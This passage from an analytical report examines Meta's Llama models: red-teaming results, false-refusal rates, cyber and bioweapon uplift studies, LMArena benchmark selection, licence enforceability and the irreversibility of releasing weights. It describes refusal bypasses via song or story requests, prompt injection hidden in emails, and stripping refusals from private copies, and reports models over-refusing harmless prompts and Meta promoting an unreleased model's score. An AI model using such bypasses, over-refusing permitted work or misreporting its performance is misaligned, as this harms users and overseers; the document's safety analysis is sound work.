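Meta also assembled a red team to provoke bad output that the developers could then train against. Its more than 350 members included employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as election fraud and cybersecurity. The testers found that early versions would label a request inappropriate and then carry it out anyway, and that asking for a song or a story usually got around a refusal. Over several rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or about one every two hours. An attacker with a private copy of the weights could keep trying for that long without being observed.

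The red team tested only the model's English output. The paper has little more than a sentence on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, calling the findings "marginal" and saying that Meta dealt with them.

The Llama 2 paper reports results for a 34-billion-parameter model alongside the others, but a footnote says Meta was delaying its release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". The model had done reasonably well in a test with about 2,000 hostile prompts, where its rate of unsafe answers was close to that of Falcon, a rival open model (the two rates were 3.88 and 4.45 per cent). The paper doesn't explain how much red-teaming would have been enough, or why the 70-billion model had met the standard and this one had not.

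### Refusing too much

Safety training led the model to refuse some legitimate requests because it wrongly treated them as unsafe. Touvron and colleagues found that these false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent. They were much more common on a set of 210 prompts designed to look dangerous without being so, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and the rate rose as the team added more safety data. The dessert name "Sex in a pan" also made the model more cautious. The team concedes that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far".

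*XSTest* (2023), an outside test suite published a month later, found the same fault in several leading models and attributed it to "lexical overfitting", in which a model learns to react to certain words regardless of the request. One Llama 2 version in the test dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful", while another answered it.

Meta continued to test Llama 2 after releasing it in July 2023. In December, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reported results for seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30 per cent of the test cases and complied with 53 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The same month, Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a separate safety model that screens both the prompts a chatbot receives and the answers it gives. Both would have been useful in July,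 when Meta could still have changed what people downloaded.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta's Llama Team published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, addresses the refusal problem. All its results are for Llama 3.1, although the first Llama 3 models had been public since April. The team tracked both the violation rate, which measures how often a model gives unsafe answers, and the false refusal rate. It noted that a model that always refuses is perfectly safe but useless. The training data therefore paired hostile prompts with harmless ones that resembled them, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety examples to reach the same standard. Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so the team collected separate data for each.

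The paper claims a "much better balance" between helpfulness and safety than in Llama 2. This is plausible, because the team was now training the model not to refuse harmless requests, a fault that users had met in Llama 2. But readers cannot check the claim, because Meta wrote the test prompts, more than 4,000 for each language or ability, and kept them private. Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers and left the competing models unnamed for that reason. Even on Meta's own tests, the 405-billion-parameter model still refused more harmless requests than an unnamed open rival, though it gave far fewer unsafe answers.

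Developers who wanted more protection could add Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks text for 13 categories of harm, such as hate and privacy violations, and for abuse of code tools. Using it on both prompts and answers in English cut violations by 86 per cent but roughly doubled false refusals. Checking only the answers cut violations by 75 per cent and increased false refusals by 25 per cent. Most developers would probably be better off with the second setting. Each developer could choose, which is an advantage over building the same level of caution into the weights for everyone.

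### Whether Llama 3.1 helped attackers

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost 50 times as much computation as it had used for the largest Llama 2 model. The training data came to 15.6 trillion tokens, of which a quarter were mathematics and reasoning and 17 per cent were code. On MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, the model scored 87.3 per cent, between GPT-4 at 85.1 and GPT-4o at 89.1. A model this capable might help people do serious damage, so Meta ran two studies of uplift, its term for the added risk compared with existing tools such as web search.

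*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design of the hacking study. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but without that expertise. Each had an hour to break into a practice computer using the internet, then an hour on a different computer with Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window. Half of each group got the two computers in the opposite order, in case one was harder. The participants used a version of the model without moderation, which suits a study of open weights because a determined attacker would try to remove the refusals.

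The study leader marked progress through four phases: finding which services the computer was running, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, or 22 per cent more. Where they reached the same phase both times, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with it. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). No novice gained full control in either hour.

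Meta accurately summarised this as no significant uplift, but the results are compatible with either no help or a useful amount of help for beginners. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first may have improved their results. On the other hand, some participants may have been tired or late for meetings, and one was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because observers were watching. Wan and colleagues admit that they could detect only large effects and that they had wanted more participants. They also chose computers from the hosting site's easiest difficulty level. In a survey afterwards, 22 of the 31 novices thought they had learned faster with the model.

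In the same paper, Wan and colleagues tested whether the models could attack a network on their own. In 43 attempts, the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models often found the services running on a target but never exploited a weakness. The tests used simple prompts and one agent, without fine-tuning or more elaborate software around the model, and Wan and colleagues expected that attackers who added these might do better. The 2024 weights will work with agent software from any later year, so to judge the risk fully, Meta would have had to anticipate tools that did not yet exist.

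To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, the Llama Team gave pairs of people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some pairs had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3 with web search, software for calculations, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on how the attackers would obtain, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. The team found no significant improvement from the model, either overall or for biological and chemical plans separately, and concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing such attacks.

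*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a carefully designed study but omits the figures a reader needs to judge the result. The team had done a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and was satisfied with its sample. But the paper doesn't give the number of participants, the smallest effect the study could have detected, or the scores. Its account of the hacking study is much easier to assess because Wan and colleagues published the details separately.

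Other studies from that period had similar results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, reports that every study comparing language models against internet access found a non-significant increase in risk. One of the larger studies had 45 participants. Repeated small, non-significant increases would be expected if the models helped slightly and the studies were too small to confirm it. The review also notes that attackers need more than knowledge, so a better plan may not lead to a working weapon.

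Researchers have since run much larger tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study with 527 usable teams, drawn from more than 2,000 registrants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on novices who spent weeks on tasks such as molecular cloning and cell culture, with or without language models, whereas Meta had asked only for a written plan.

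The comparison has also changed. Meta compared Llama 3 with the internet alone, but a model adds less risk if people can already get an equally helpful one. In November 2026 the developer Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

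In Meta's studies, Llama 3.1 (July 2024) did not turn beginners into capable hackers within an hour, and nothing published suggests that it had a large effect on weapons planning. The studies could easily have missed smaller effects, and their results can't be assumed to hold for the stronger models that followed.

### Llama 4's shorter record

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025 without a comparable paper. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, reports finding only a general introduction on Meta's website. The main technical document is the model card, a copy of which appears as Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025). It gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The training data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot, whereas Llama 2 used no data from Meta's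 products. The card does not identify the public datasets, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index of what developers disclose, gave Meta zero on that question.

Meta also adopted a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4. The Llama 3 team had considered this design but rejected it because an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, was more stable to train. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) reports that some of Maverick's layers are still dense. In the others, every token passes through one shared expert, or group of weights, and one of 128 specialised experts. Meta also used the unreleased Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick.

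The Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers each devote about a dozen pages of their main text to safety, while the Llama 4 card has a short passage, which the document archive ConductAtlas reproduces in part. In it Meta describes regular red teaming and names three areas of concern: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. Llama 3's documents covered the same subjects, but they also gave the hacking study's participants, tasks and results and a list of weaknesses, and the card has no comparable detail.

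Meta may have tested Llama 4 at least as thoroughly as Llama 3, but the public had less evidence about the newer, more capable models. This was a step backwards for a company that presented openness as a way to make AI safer. The card was more specific about what other people should do. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* repeats its advice that developers "should deploy" Llama Guard and two other protective tools with Llama models.

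### The LMArena ranking

Meta's promotion of Llama 4 relied partly on LMArena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. *The Llama 4 Herd* states that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat" version. Meta published the weights of a different version.

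The published version did far worse, coming 32nd, according to a blog post by the software company remio. The two positions belong to different models, although the post describes the change as a drop in Maverick's ranking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, blamed disappointing results on differences between the services running Llama 4. Faulty set-ups can make a model perform badly in its first days, but they do not explain why Meta advertised the score of a version that nobody could download.

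*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the website, was published the same month and suggests that Meta had tried many versions there. It lists at least 18 unannounced models, with names such as "kronus" and "polus", whose answers identified them as Llama or as Meta's work. A model's account of its own origin can be wrong, particularly if its developer trained it on another model's output, but so many consistent answers are hard to dismiss. Private trials are a sensible way to learn what people like, but publishing only the best result is misleading because ratings contain random error. If 18 equally good models had ratings with a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 18 points too high.

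Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta to start his own company, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was on his way out and had not led the Llama 4 team, so he had little reason to protect the team. But he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and his account agrees with what outsiders had already worked out about LMArena.

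LeCun's remark also casts some doubt on Meta's other figures. Meta's *Llama 4* page lists Maverick at 73.4 per cent on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, and 90 per cent on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. LeCun did not say which benchmarks he meant, so these scores may be sound.

Outsiders can run such tests because they have the weights, which is also why people noticed the mismatch on LMArena almost immediately. If Llama 4 had been available only through Meta's servers, Meta could have quietly replaced one version with the other. Open weights let the public check Meta's claims about ability, but were less useful for checking its claims about safety, because the test prompts were private and few people can organise a six-hour exercise with weapons specialists.

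### Where the corrections went

Across the three generations, Meta responded to faults found by its own tests or by other people. It corrected some in the weights of the next model. For others, it published separate tools that anyone running a model could add.

| Fault | Meta's response | What the owner of an older copy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 refuses harmless requests | Harmless look-alike prompts in Llama 3's training | Switch to a newer model or retrain the old one |
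| Llama 2's safety work covers only English output | Separate safety data for each language Llama 3.1 supports | Switch or retrain |
| Models suggest insecure code | Code Shield, a filter for generated code | Install the filter |
| Hidden instructions in a text can take over a model | Prompt Guard, a small model that detects them | Install the filter |
| Llama Guard 3 checks only text | Llama Guard 4, which also checks images | Replace the filter |

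The filters partly made up for faults that Meta had not managed to remove through training. In the 2023 tests, models had suggested insecure code about 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B did so 31 per cent of the time when completing code and 39 per cent when writing it from instructions, and larger models tended to do so more often.

Prompt injection, the fourth fault in the table, was similarly hard to eliminate. An attacker might, for example, hide a command in an email so that an AI assistant reading the email obeys it. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), published with the first Llama 3 models, found that between 26 and 41 per cent of such attacks succeeded against each model tested. Three months later, about 22 per cent succeeded against the 405-billion model. Prompt Guard caught 71 per cent of the indirect attacks in one of Meta's tests.

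Someone still running an old model such as Llama 2 could at least add Llama Guard 3 as a filter, or the newer Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* describes as covering both text and images. Wan and colleagues wrote that "benign" hosting companies could reduce misuse by monitoring requests and running Llama Guard, but someone using a private copy to plan a cyberattack would leave the filter out.

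A copy of Llama 2-Chat from July 2023 still has the same trouble with the Christmas Crack question, even if later models handle it well. Meta calls the model "static" in the Llama 2 card and promises that future versions "will be released as we improve model safety with community feedback". In the Llama 4 card, Meta still calls the model static but says only that future versions "may be released", and it replaces "model safety" with "model behavior".

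## The Llama licences and whether they can be enforced

Every model from Llama 2 to Llama 4 came with a community licence and an acceptable use policy. Meta wrote these terms to apply to the weights even after people copy and share them. Someone who runs an old copy of Llama can ignore Meta's newer models and filters, but the terms are harder to escape, at least on paper. If courts enforce them, Meta keeps some control over copies it can no longer change or withdraw.

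### What users agreed to

The community licences share most of their text, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is typical. It gives anyone who accepts it a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the model, and people who modify the model own their modifications. The conditions changed from version to version.

| Term | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 |
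|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the version's release | Need Meta's permission | Same | Same | Same |
| Using the model or its output to train other models | Forbidden, except to improve Llama itself | Same | Allowed, with a naming rule | Same as 3.1 |
| Name of a published model made with Llama | No rule | Must begin with "Llama 3" | Must begin with "Llama" | Same as 3.1 |
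| Label on products | None | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" | Same as 3.1 |
| Acceptable use policy | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Termination | Meta may end the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model | Same | Same | Same |
| EU companies and residents | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | No rights to multimodal models |

The rule on training other models changed most. A company could not use text written by Llama 2 or Llama 3 to train a rival model. With Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this but asked for credit. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write training text for a new model. The new model's name must begin with "Llama", even though it contains none of Llama's weights.

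The label applies to products that contain Llama. Meta accepts a mention in the first few sentences of a blog post or "about" page, but not one on the last page of a four-page article.

The acceptable use policy forbids many activities, including military use, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure. Some of these bans are broader than users might expect. An electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid, though it may use the model for other work. Meta defines disinformation as false or misleading information that is intended to deceive people "(or does)". Read literally, this covers someone who repeats one of Llama's factual errors in good faith, if anyone believes it. Any breach is grounds for termination, so Meta could probably find a reason to end many users' licences.

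Meta also invites researchers, government agencies and their partners to request exceptions to the policy, and it considers each request separately. Despite the ban on military use, Meta can therefore allow one country's armed forces to use Llama and refuse another's.

The European exclusion covers multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and depends on where the user is based. A company whose main office is in Paris has no right to build on these models, but a company based in Chicago may do so, even with programmers in a Paris office, and may sell the result throughout the EU. An EU resident who works for the Chicago company may use the models at work but not for a hobby project at home. Ordinary customers in the EU may use products that contain the models, so the rule does little to protect them from a faulty model. Both published Llama 4 models accept images, so European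 developers had no rights to any of that release.

Under a less noticed clause of the Llama 3.2 licence, anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property loses the licence on the day they file. A newspaper that built its search tool on Llama would have to give up the tool if it sued Meta over the use of its articles in training. Users must also cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads a third party to sue Meta.

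### Who the 700-million limit catches

The user limit in the Llama 3.2 licence applies only to companies that had more than 700 million monthly active users "on the Llama 3.2 version release date", counted over the preceding calendar month. Meta released that version on 25 September 2024, so the relevant month is August 2024, and later growth does not trigger the limit.

Suppose a messaging company had 650 million users in August 2024, started using Llama 3.2 that autumn and reached 750 million users in March 2025. It would not need Meta's permission to use Llama 3.2, because only its August count matters for that version, and that was below the limit. It could grow to two billion users and still use Llama 3.2 for free. But it would need permission to use Llama 4. Meta released that version on 5 April 2025, so the March count applies, and that was over the limit.

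Under the same wording, a company that had 720 million users in August 2024 and lost half of them over the next year would still need permission to use Llama 3.2. A start-up founded after the release date had no users to count, so the limit does not apply to it, however large it grows. The effect of a takeover is less clear, because the count includes users of a licensee's affiliates and the licence does not specify whether that means its affiliates on the release date or its current ones. A very large company that buys a small company using Llama could argue that only affiliates on the release date count.

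Meta counts everyone who uses a company's apps or hardware towards the limit of 700 million users, including people who never use a Llama feature. Very few companies had that many users, and most of those competed with Meta in some way. The limit stopped them from getting a free model at Meta's expense, without slowing Llama's spread among everyone else. It has little bearing on safety, because a company of that size can afford to train its own models.

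### Copyright

Meta's two main legal options against someone who breaks these terms are to sue for copyright infringement or for breach of contract. Copyright would be more powerful, because it applies even to people who never agreed to the terms. It also allows a company to send takedown notices to websites, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak in March 2023.

Copyright may not cover weights, which would make the licences harder to enforce. American copyright law protects original works by human authors, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers to reduce prediction errors, and no engineer picks any of them. The cost of training doesn't help Meta's case either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, however much work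 had gone into it, because an alphabetical list of names shows no creativity.

Meta can argue that human decisions shaped the weights, since its engineers chose the training text, designed the architecture, and decided which answers to reward. American law also protects computer programs, which it defines broadly as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer, and weights arguably fit that description. But a creative choice of documents might earn protection for the collection without extending it to numbers that a program later calculated from it. Meta's claim to the code and documentation that come with the weights is much safer, since people wrote them, but they are also the parts that a determined user can most easily replace.

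Even if copyright protects the weights, it wouldn't help Meta enforce every clause of the licence. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a video game bot, the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term is infringement only when the term concerns a right that copyright gives the owner, such as copying or distribution. Under this test, a company that distributes Llama without the required notice might well be infringing. Using a lawfully downloaded copy to write fake news breaks a term about what users may write, which is further from the rights copyright protects. Copyright is therefore least useful to Meta for enforcing the acceptable use policy, the part of the licence most concerned with harm.

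### Contract

A contract can cover things that copyright cannot, if both sides agree to it. People who get Llama from Meta click "I Accept" before they download it, and American courts usually uphold agreements made this way.

The best precedent for Meta is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which also involved telephone listings. ProCD sold a database of them on a disc, with a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and put the listings online for a fee. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the appeals court still held Zeidenberg to the licence, which had appeared on the screen each time the program ran. If copyright does not protect weights either, Meta could still enforce its licence as a contract.

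The same judgment shows a limit of contract, since the court observed that a stranger who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence. Open weights put many people in that position. Meta tries to bind them by requiring anyone who passes Llama on to include a copy of the licence, and by stating in the licence that using the model counts as accepting the terms. That may work for someone who downloads the model from a page that displays the licence prominently. It is much weaker against someone whose copy came without the licence, because courts generally ask whether a person had fair notice of the terms and did something to show agreement. Meta could sue whoever removed the licence, if it could find them.

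Other courts are less willing to enforce contracts than the one in ProCD. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company much the same control as copyright. A federal judge in San Francisco relied on that principle in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had tried to use its terms of service to stop a company from copying public posts, and the judge objected that X was trying to build a private copyright system for material it did not own. Meta's position is different, because it made the weights, whereas X's users wrote the posts. However, Meta chose California law and courts for its licences, so any case would probably start with judges who know that ruling. The ban on training rival models with Llama 2's output looks more vulnerable to this objection than a ban on helping terrorists, because the training ban's main purpose is to limit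 competition.

The remedies for a breach are also weak. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and Meta gave the model away. If a developer leaves "Llama" out of a model's name, Meta loses some publicity, which is hard to value in money. A court could order the developer to comply, but that takes time, and a Californian court has little practical power over a user in another country with no assets in the United States.

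Meta can also terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model and stop using it. The licence lists only three sections that remain in force after termination, on warranties, liability and the choice of courts, and the acceptable use policy is not among them. If the user refuses to delete their copy, Meta has to sue over the refusal or fall back on an uncertain copyright claim. Termination does not disable the model, so an abuser who keeps quiet can go on running it.

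### Who complies

Meta can enforce these terms only if it learns of a breach. It says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model writes back, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. It can check a model's name or a product's website, but it has no comparable way to find out whether someone is using Llama to plan a fraud.

Compliance has been poor even with the rules that outsiders can easily check. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, says "almost no one complies" with the duty to display a "Built with" label on products. This is a well-informed observer's impression, with no count behind it. Compliance with the rule that model names must begin with "Llama" is mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model based on Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which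 breaks the rule. Nvidia followed it with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

There is little public evidence that Meta has enforced the Llama licences. The best-documented case is still the takedown requests of 2023, which concerned the first LLaMA and predated the community licence. Meta may have settled other disputes by private letter, so the lack of public cases does not prove that it ignored every breach, but private enforcement does little to deter others.

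The licences probably have the most influence on large, law-abiding companies, which are the users Meta has least reason to worry about. Their lawyers read the terms before a product goes on sale, and they have money and reputations to lose. The questions in Meta's FAQ also suggest that some companies are trying to comply. They include whether a foreign company with an EU affiliate may use the multimodal models, and whether a certified operator of critical infrastructure under German law may use Llama for other work.

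### Whether Llama is open source

Meta has often described Llama as open source, a description the Open Source Initiative has disputed since Llama 2 came out in July 2023. The Initiative objects mainly to the restrictions on use. Its definition of open-source software bars licences from discriminating against people or fields of activity. Llama's licences do both, through the user limit and the acceptable use policy, and the later ones also exclude European developers from some models. The licences would fail this part of the definition even if Meta published all of its training data.

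When the Open Source Initiative published its separate definition for AI in October 2024, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open source AI and that the old ones did not fit such complex systems. This is a reasonable argument about training data, because definitions written for ordinary software did not have to settle whether "source" includes trillions of words of other people's writing. It is weaker for freedom of use, which means much the same for a model as for other software. Meta is more careful in its FAQ, where it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they have a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no.

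A company that publishes a powerful tool may reasonably want to forbid its use for weapons or child abuse, which an open source licence would not let it do. But most of the worst uses are already crimes, and a licence does little more to deter someone willing to commit them. Meta's bans matter more for legal activities that it dislikes or fears, such as using a model that makes things up to run a power grid.

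The open-source label has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models and relaxes some of them for free and open-source releases. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains that the exemption covers only part of Article 53 and does not apply to models with systemic risk. An exempt developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and companies building on the model would otherwise receive. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

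The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. A model above the threshold cannot use the exemption, whatever its licence, unless its developer persuades regulators that the presumption is wrong. Llama 4 Scout is newer but used only 17 billion weights at a time. With 40 trillion training tokens, its total is about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

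Whether Scout qualifies for the exemption therefore depends on its licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some purposes. Meta's 700-million-user limit appears to be such a restriction. If so, Meta could not claim the exemption for Scout, though it could still advertise the model as open source. The exemption favours releases that give outsiders the most freedom, but excludes the models that could do the most damage.

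### The licences of 2026

Meta replaced the community licence with two very different sets of terms for its Muse models. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which has been used for ordinary software since 2004. Users must keep the copyright notices and mark any files they change. The licence lets them sell the model, train other models on its output, or use it for military work. It has no acceptable use policy and no limit on the size of the companies that use the model.

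The Apache licence is also irrevocable. A user who sues over patents in the software can lose the patent rights that come with it, but Meta cannot cancel the copyright licence just because it changes its mind or dislikes what someone is doing. Meta kept a legal power to withdraw permission for Llama, though it would have struggled to use it. It gave up that power with Glimmer. Meta may have lost little by doing so, and developers gained terms that their lawyers already understood.

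The Muse Model License, which covers Muse Spark Open, brings back most of the old conditions. Meta's announcement of the model included only one sentence on the terms. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and that military and critical infrastructure uses are forbidden, as they were for Llama. Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026) gives the same label and adds that Meta does not intend the model for anyone under 18. Lambert gives the label as "Built with Muse" and confirms that users must accept an acceptable use policy.

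Riley and Lambert disagree about the main commercial condition. Riley reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has passed 20 million dollars in gross revenue over 12 months, while developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing. Lambert reports that any company deploying the model needs an agreement if its entire business brings in more than 20 million dollars a month.

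| Company | On Riley's account | On Lambert's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that sells access to the model, with revenue of $30 million a year | Needs an agreement | Free |
| Shopping app that uses the model in its own software, with $300 million a year | Free | Needs an agreement |
| Cloud company that sells access to the model, with $300 million a year | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement |

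Riley's version is more likely because it is more specific and fits the purpose Lambert himself attributes to such clauses, which is to get a share of the revenue from companies that resell a model. Lambert may also have been thinking of a different licence, the one for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, which requires products with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

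On either account, the new condition sets a revenue threshold that can start to apply to a company as it grows. Llama's old user limit was measured only once, at release, so a small company could outgrow it without consequences. The new condition also lets Meta seek money from companies that earn it with Meta's model, whereas the old limit mostly excluded a few very large companies.

Meta should find this condition easier to enforce than anything in the acceptable use policy. Hosting companies advertise the models they offer, and Meta named seven of these companies in its announcement. They need good relations with Meta to get the next model on the day it comes out, so Meta can put pressure on them without going to court.

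The rules on output are harder to apply. According to Lambert, the conditions also cover text that the model writes and any models derived from it, which leaves developers unsure whether they can safely use that text as training data. In most cases Meta can rely only on contract, because text written by a machine generally has no human author and so no copyright. A developer who accepted the licence might be in breach for using the text, but one who collected it from public websites without knowing where it came from would not have agreed to the licence.

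Lambert considers the licence complex and "unproven in court". He expects many companies to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He thinks licences have not so far decided which models people adopt, but that non-standard terms are a needless risk for a company trying to win back developers. Meta had released Glimmer without such terms two months earlier, though that model was small enough that Meta had little revenue to protect.

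## Whether a model can be corrected after its weights are released

The licences give Meta some legal control over copies of its models, but exercising it is slow and uncertain. Correcting the models is a separate and mostly technical problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its means of dealing with faults found later. The usual argument is that the developer should therefore be more confident in a model before publishing its weights than before hosting it.

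### The controls that a developer gives up

| What a host can do after launch | What remains possible once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitor requests and trace abuse | Hosting companies can watch their own customers; nobody sees what happens on private copies |
| Filter prompts and answers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter |
| Patch the model | The developer can publish a new version; each user decides whether to switch |
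| Ban a user | A hosting company can close an account; the user can download the file instead |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can delete its own download page; existing copies still work |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reviewed an existing set of safety procedures for AI developers and marked those that assume control over a running model. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases model weights itself, so they are unlikely to be hostile to openness. They warn that when many products rely on a few base models, all of them can inherit the same flaw. The products' makers cannot easily replace the base model. A firm that has fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on its own legal documents, for example, would have to fine-tune a corrected model and test it again.

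Releasing the weights also means a developer can no longer ensure that text from its model is labeled as AI-written. A host can put a hidden watermark in all the text its model generates, but someone running a private copy can leave it out.

Hosts have less control than the table suggests. They see requests but often not what customers do with the answers, and a request for a marketing email can look much like a request for a scam. Skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Unlike the developer of a released model, however, a host can study a successful attack, close the gap and block the account.

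Cooperative operators of open-weight models can do some of this too. OpenAI offers them a filter, described in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, that checks text against a policy the operator supplies. Like Meta's Llama Guard, it protects only the people who install it.

### A fault found on day 30

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer finds a serious fault 30 days after launch and needs a week to train a corrected version. If it hosts the model, it installs the new version on day 37 and every user has the fix. If it has published the weights, day 37 is only the day on which the corrected file becomes available. Say that a tenth of the people still using the old version switch each month. The share still using it after t months is then

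0.9ᵗ,

which falls to one half when t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 months. After a year, 28 per cent still have the fault.

This assumes that everyone would like the fix. Now suppose that 2 per cent of users want the fault, perhaps because the old version helps them with something that the new one refuses. They never switch, so the share on the old version becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9ᵗ.

That is 30 per cent after a year and about 4 per cent after three years. By then nearly half of the remaining users are people who want the fault, compared with one in 50 at the start, because most of the other users have accepted the correction and none of the people it was meant to stop have done so.

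Real users might switch much faster or more slowly. When a hosting company replaces its copy, all its customers switch at once, while a neglected product may never replace its old model. The example also favors the hosted model by assuming that the developer repairs it. Meta switched off the Galactica demo within days but never fixed it.

For many faults the delay matters little, or the owner of a copy can fix the fault without waiting. Someone with the weights can train away an irritating false refusal or improve the model's Welsh, whereas a customer using a hosted model can only ask the host to do so. Outsiders with the weights can also look for faults that the developer missed. Tse and colleagues list audits for bugs and bias among the benefits of openness, along with research on a model's internal workings, some of which is impossible through an API. Openness probably helps people find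 faults and correct the ones they want corrected, but it does nothing about the 2 per cent.

Supporters of open release have a better answer to that problem. They argue that a given copy of a model should become less dangerous with time, because its weights stay the same while programmers repair the software it could have attacked, email companies improve their filters, and defenders get stronger models of their own. Attackers also get better tools, but the argument is fairly convincing for scams and cyberattacks, where defences change constantly. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because new vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies can take years.

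Official reports tend to accept that release is irreversible without concluding that weights should stay closed. The closest to an agreed international view is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the report finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. But as Tse and colleagues note, it also accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

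*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a developer does before release matters more because it can do so little afterward. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to act on warning signs earlier when they plan to publish the weights. They apply this to misuse and accidents, but not to the danger of an AI system escaping human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that danger.

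### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

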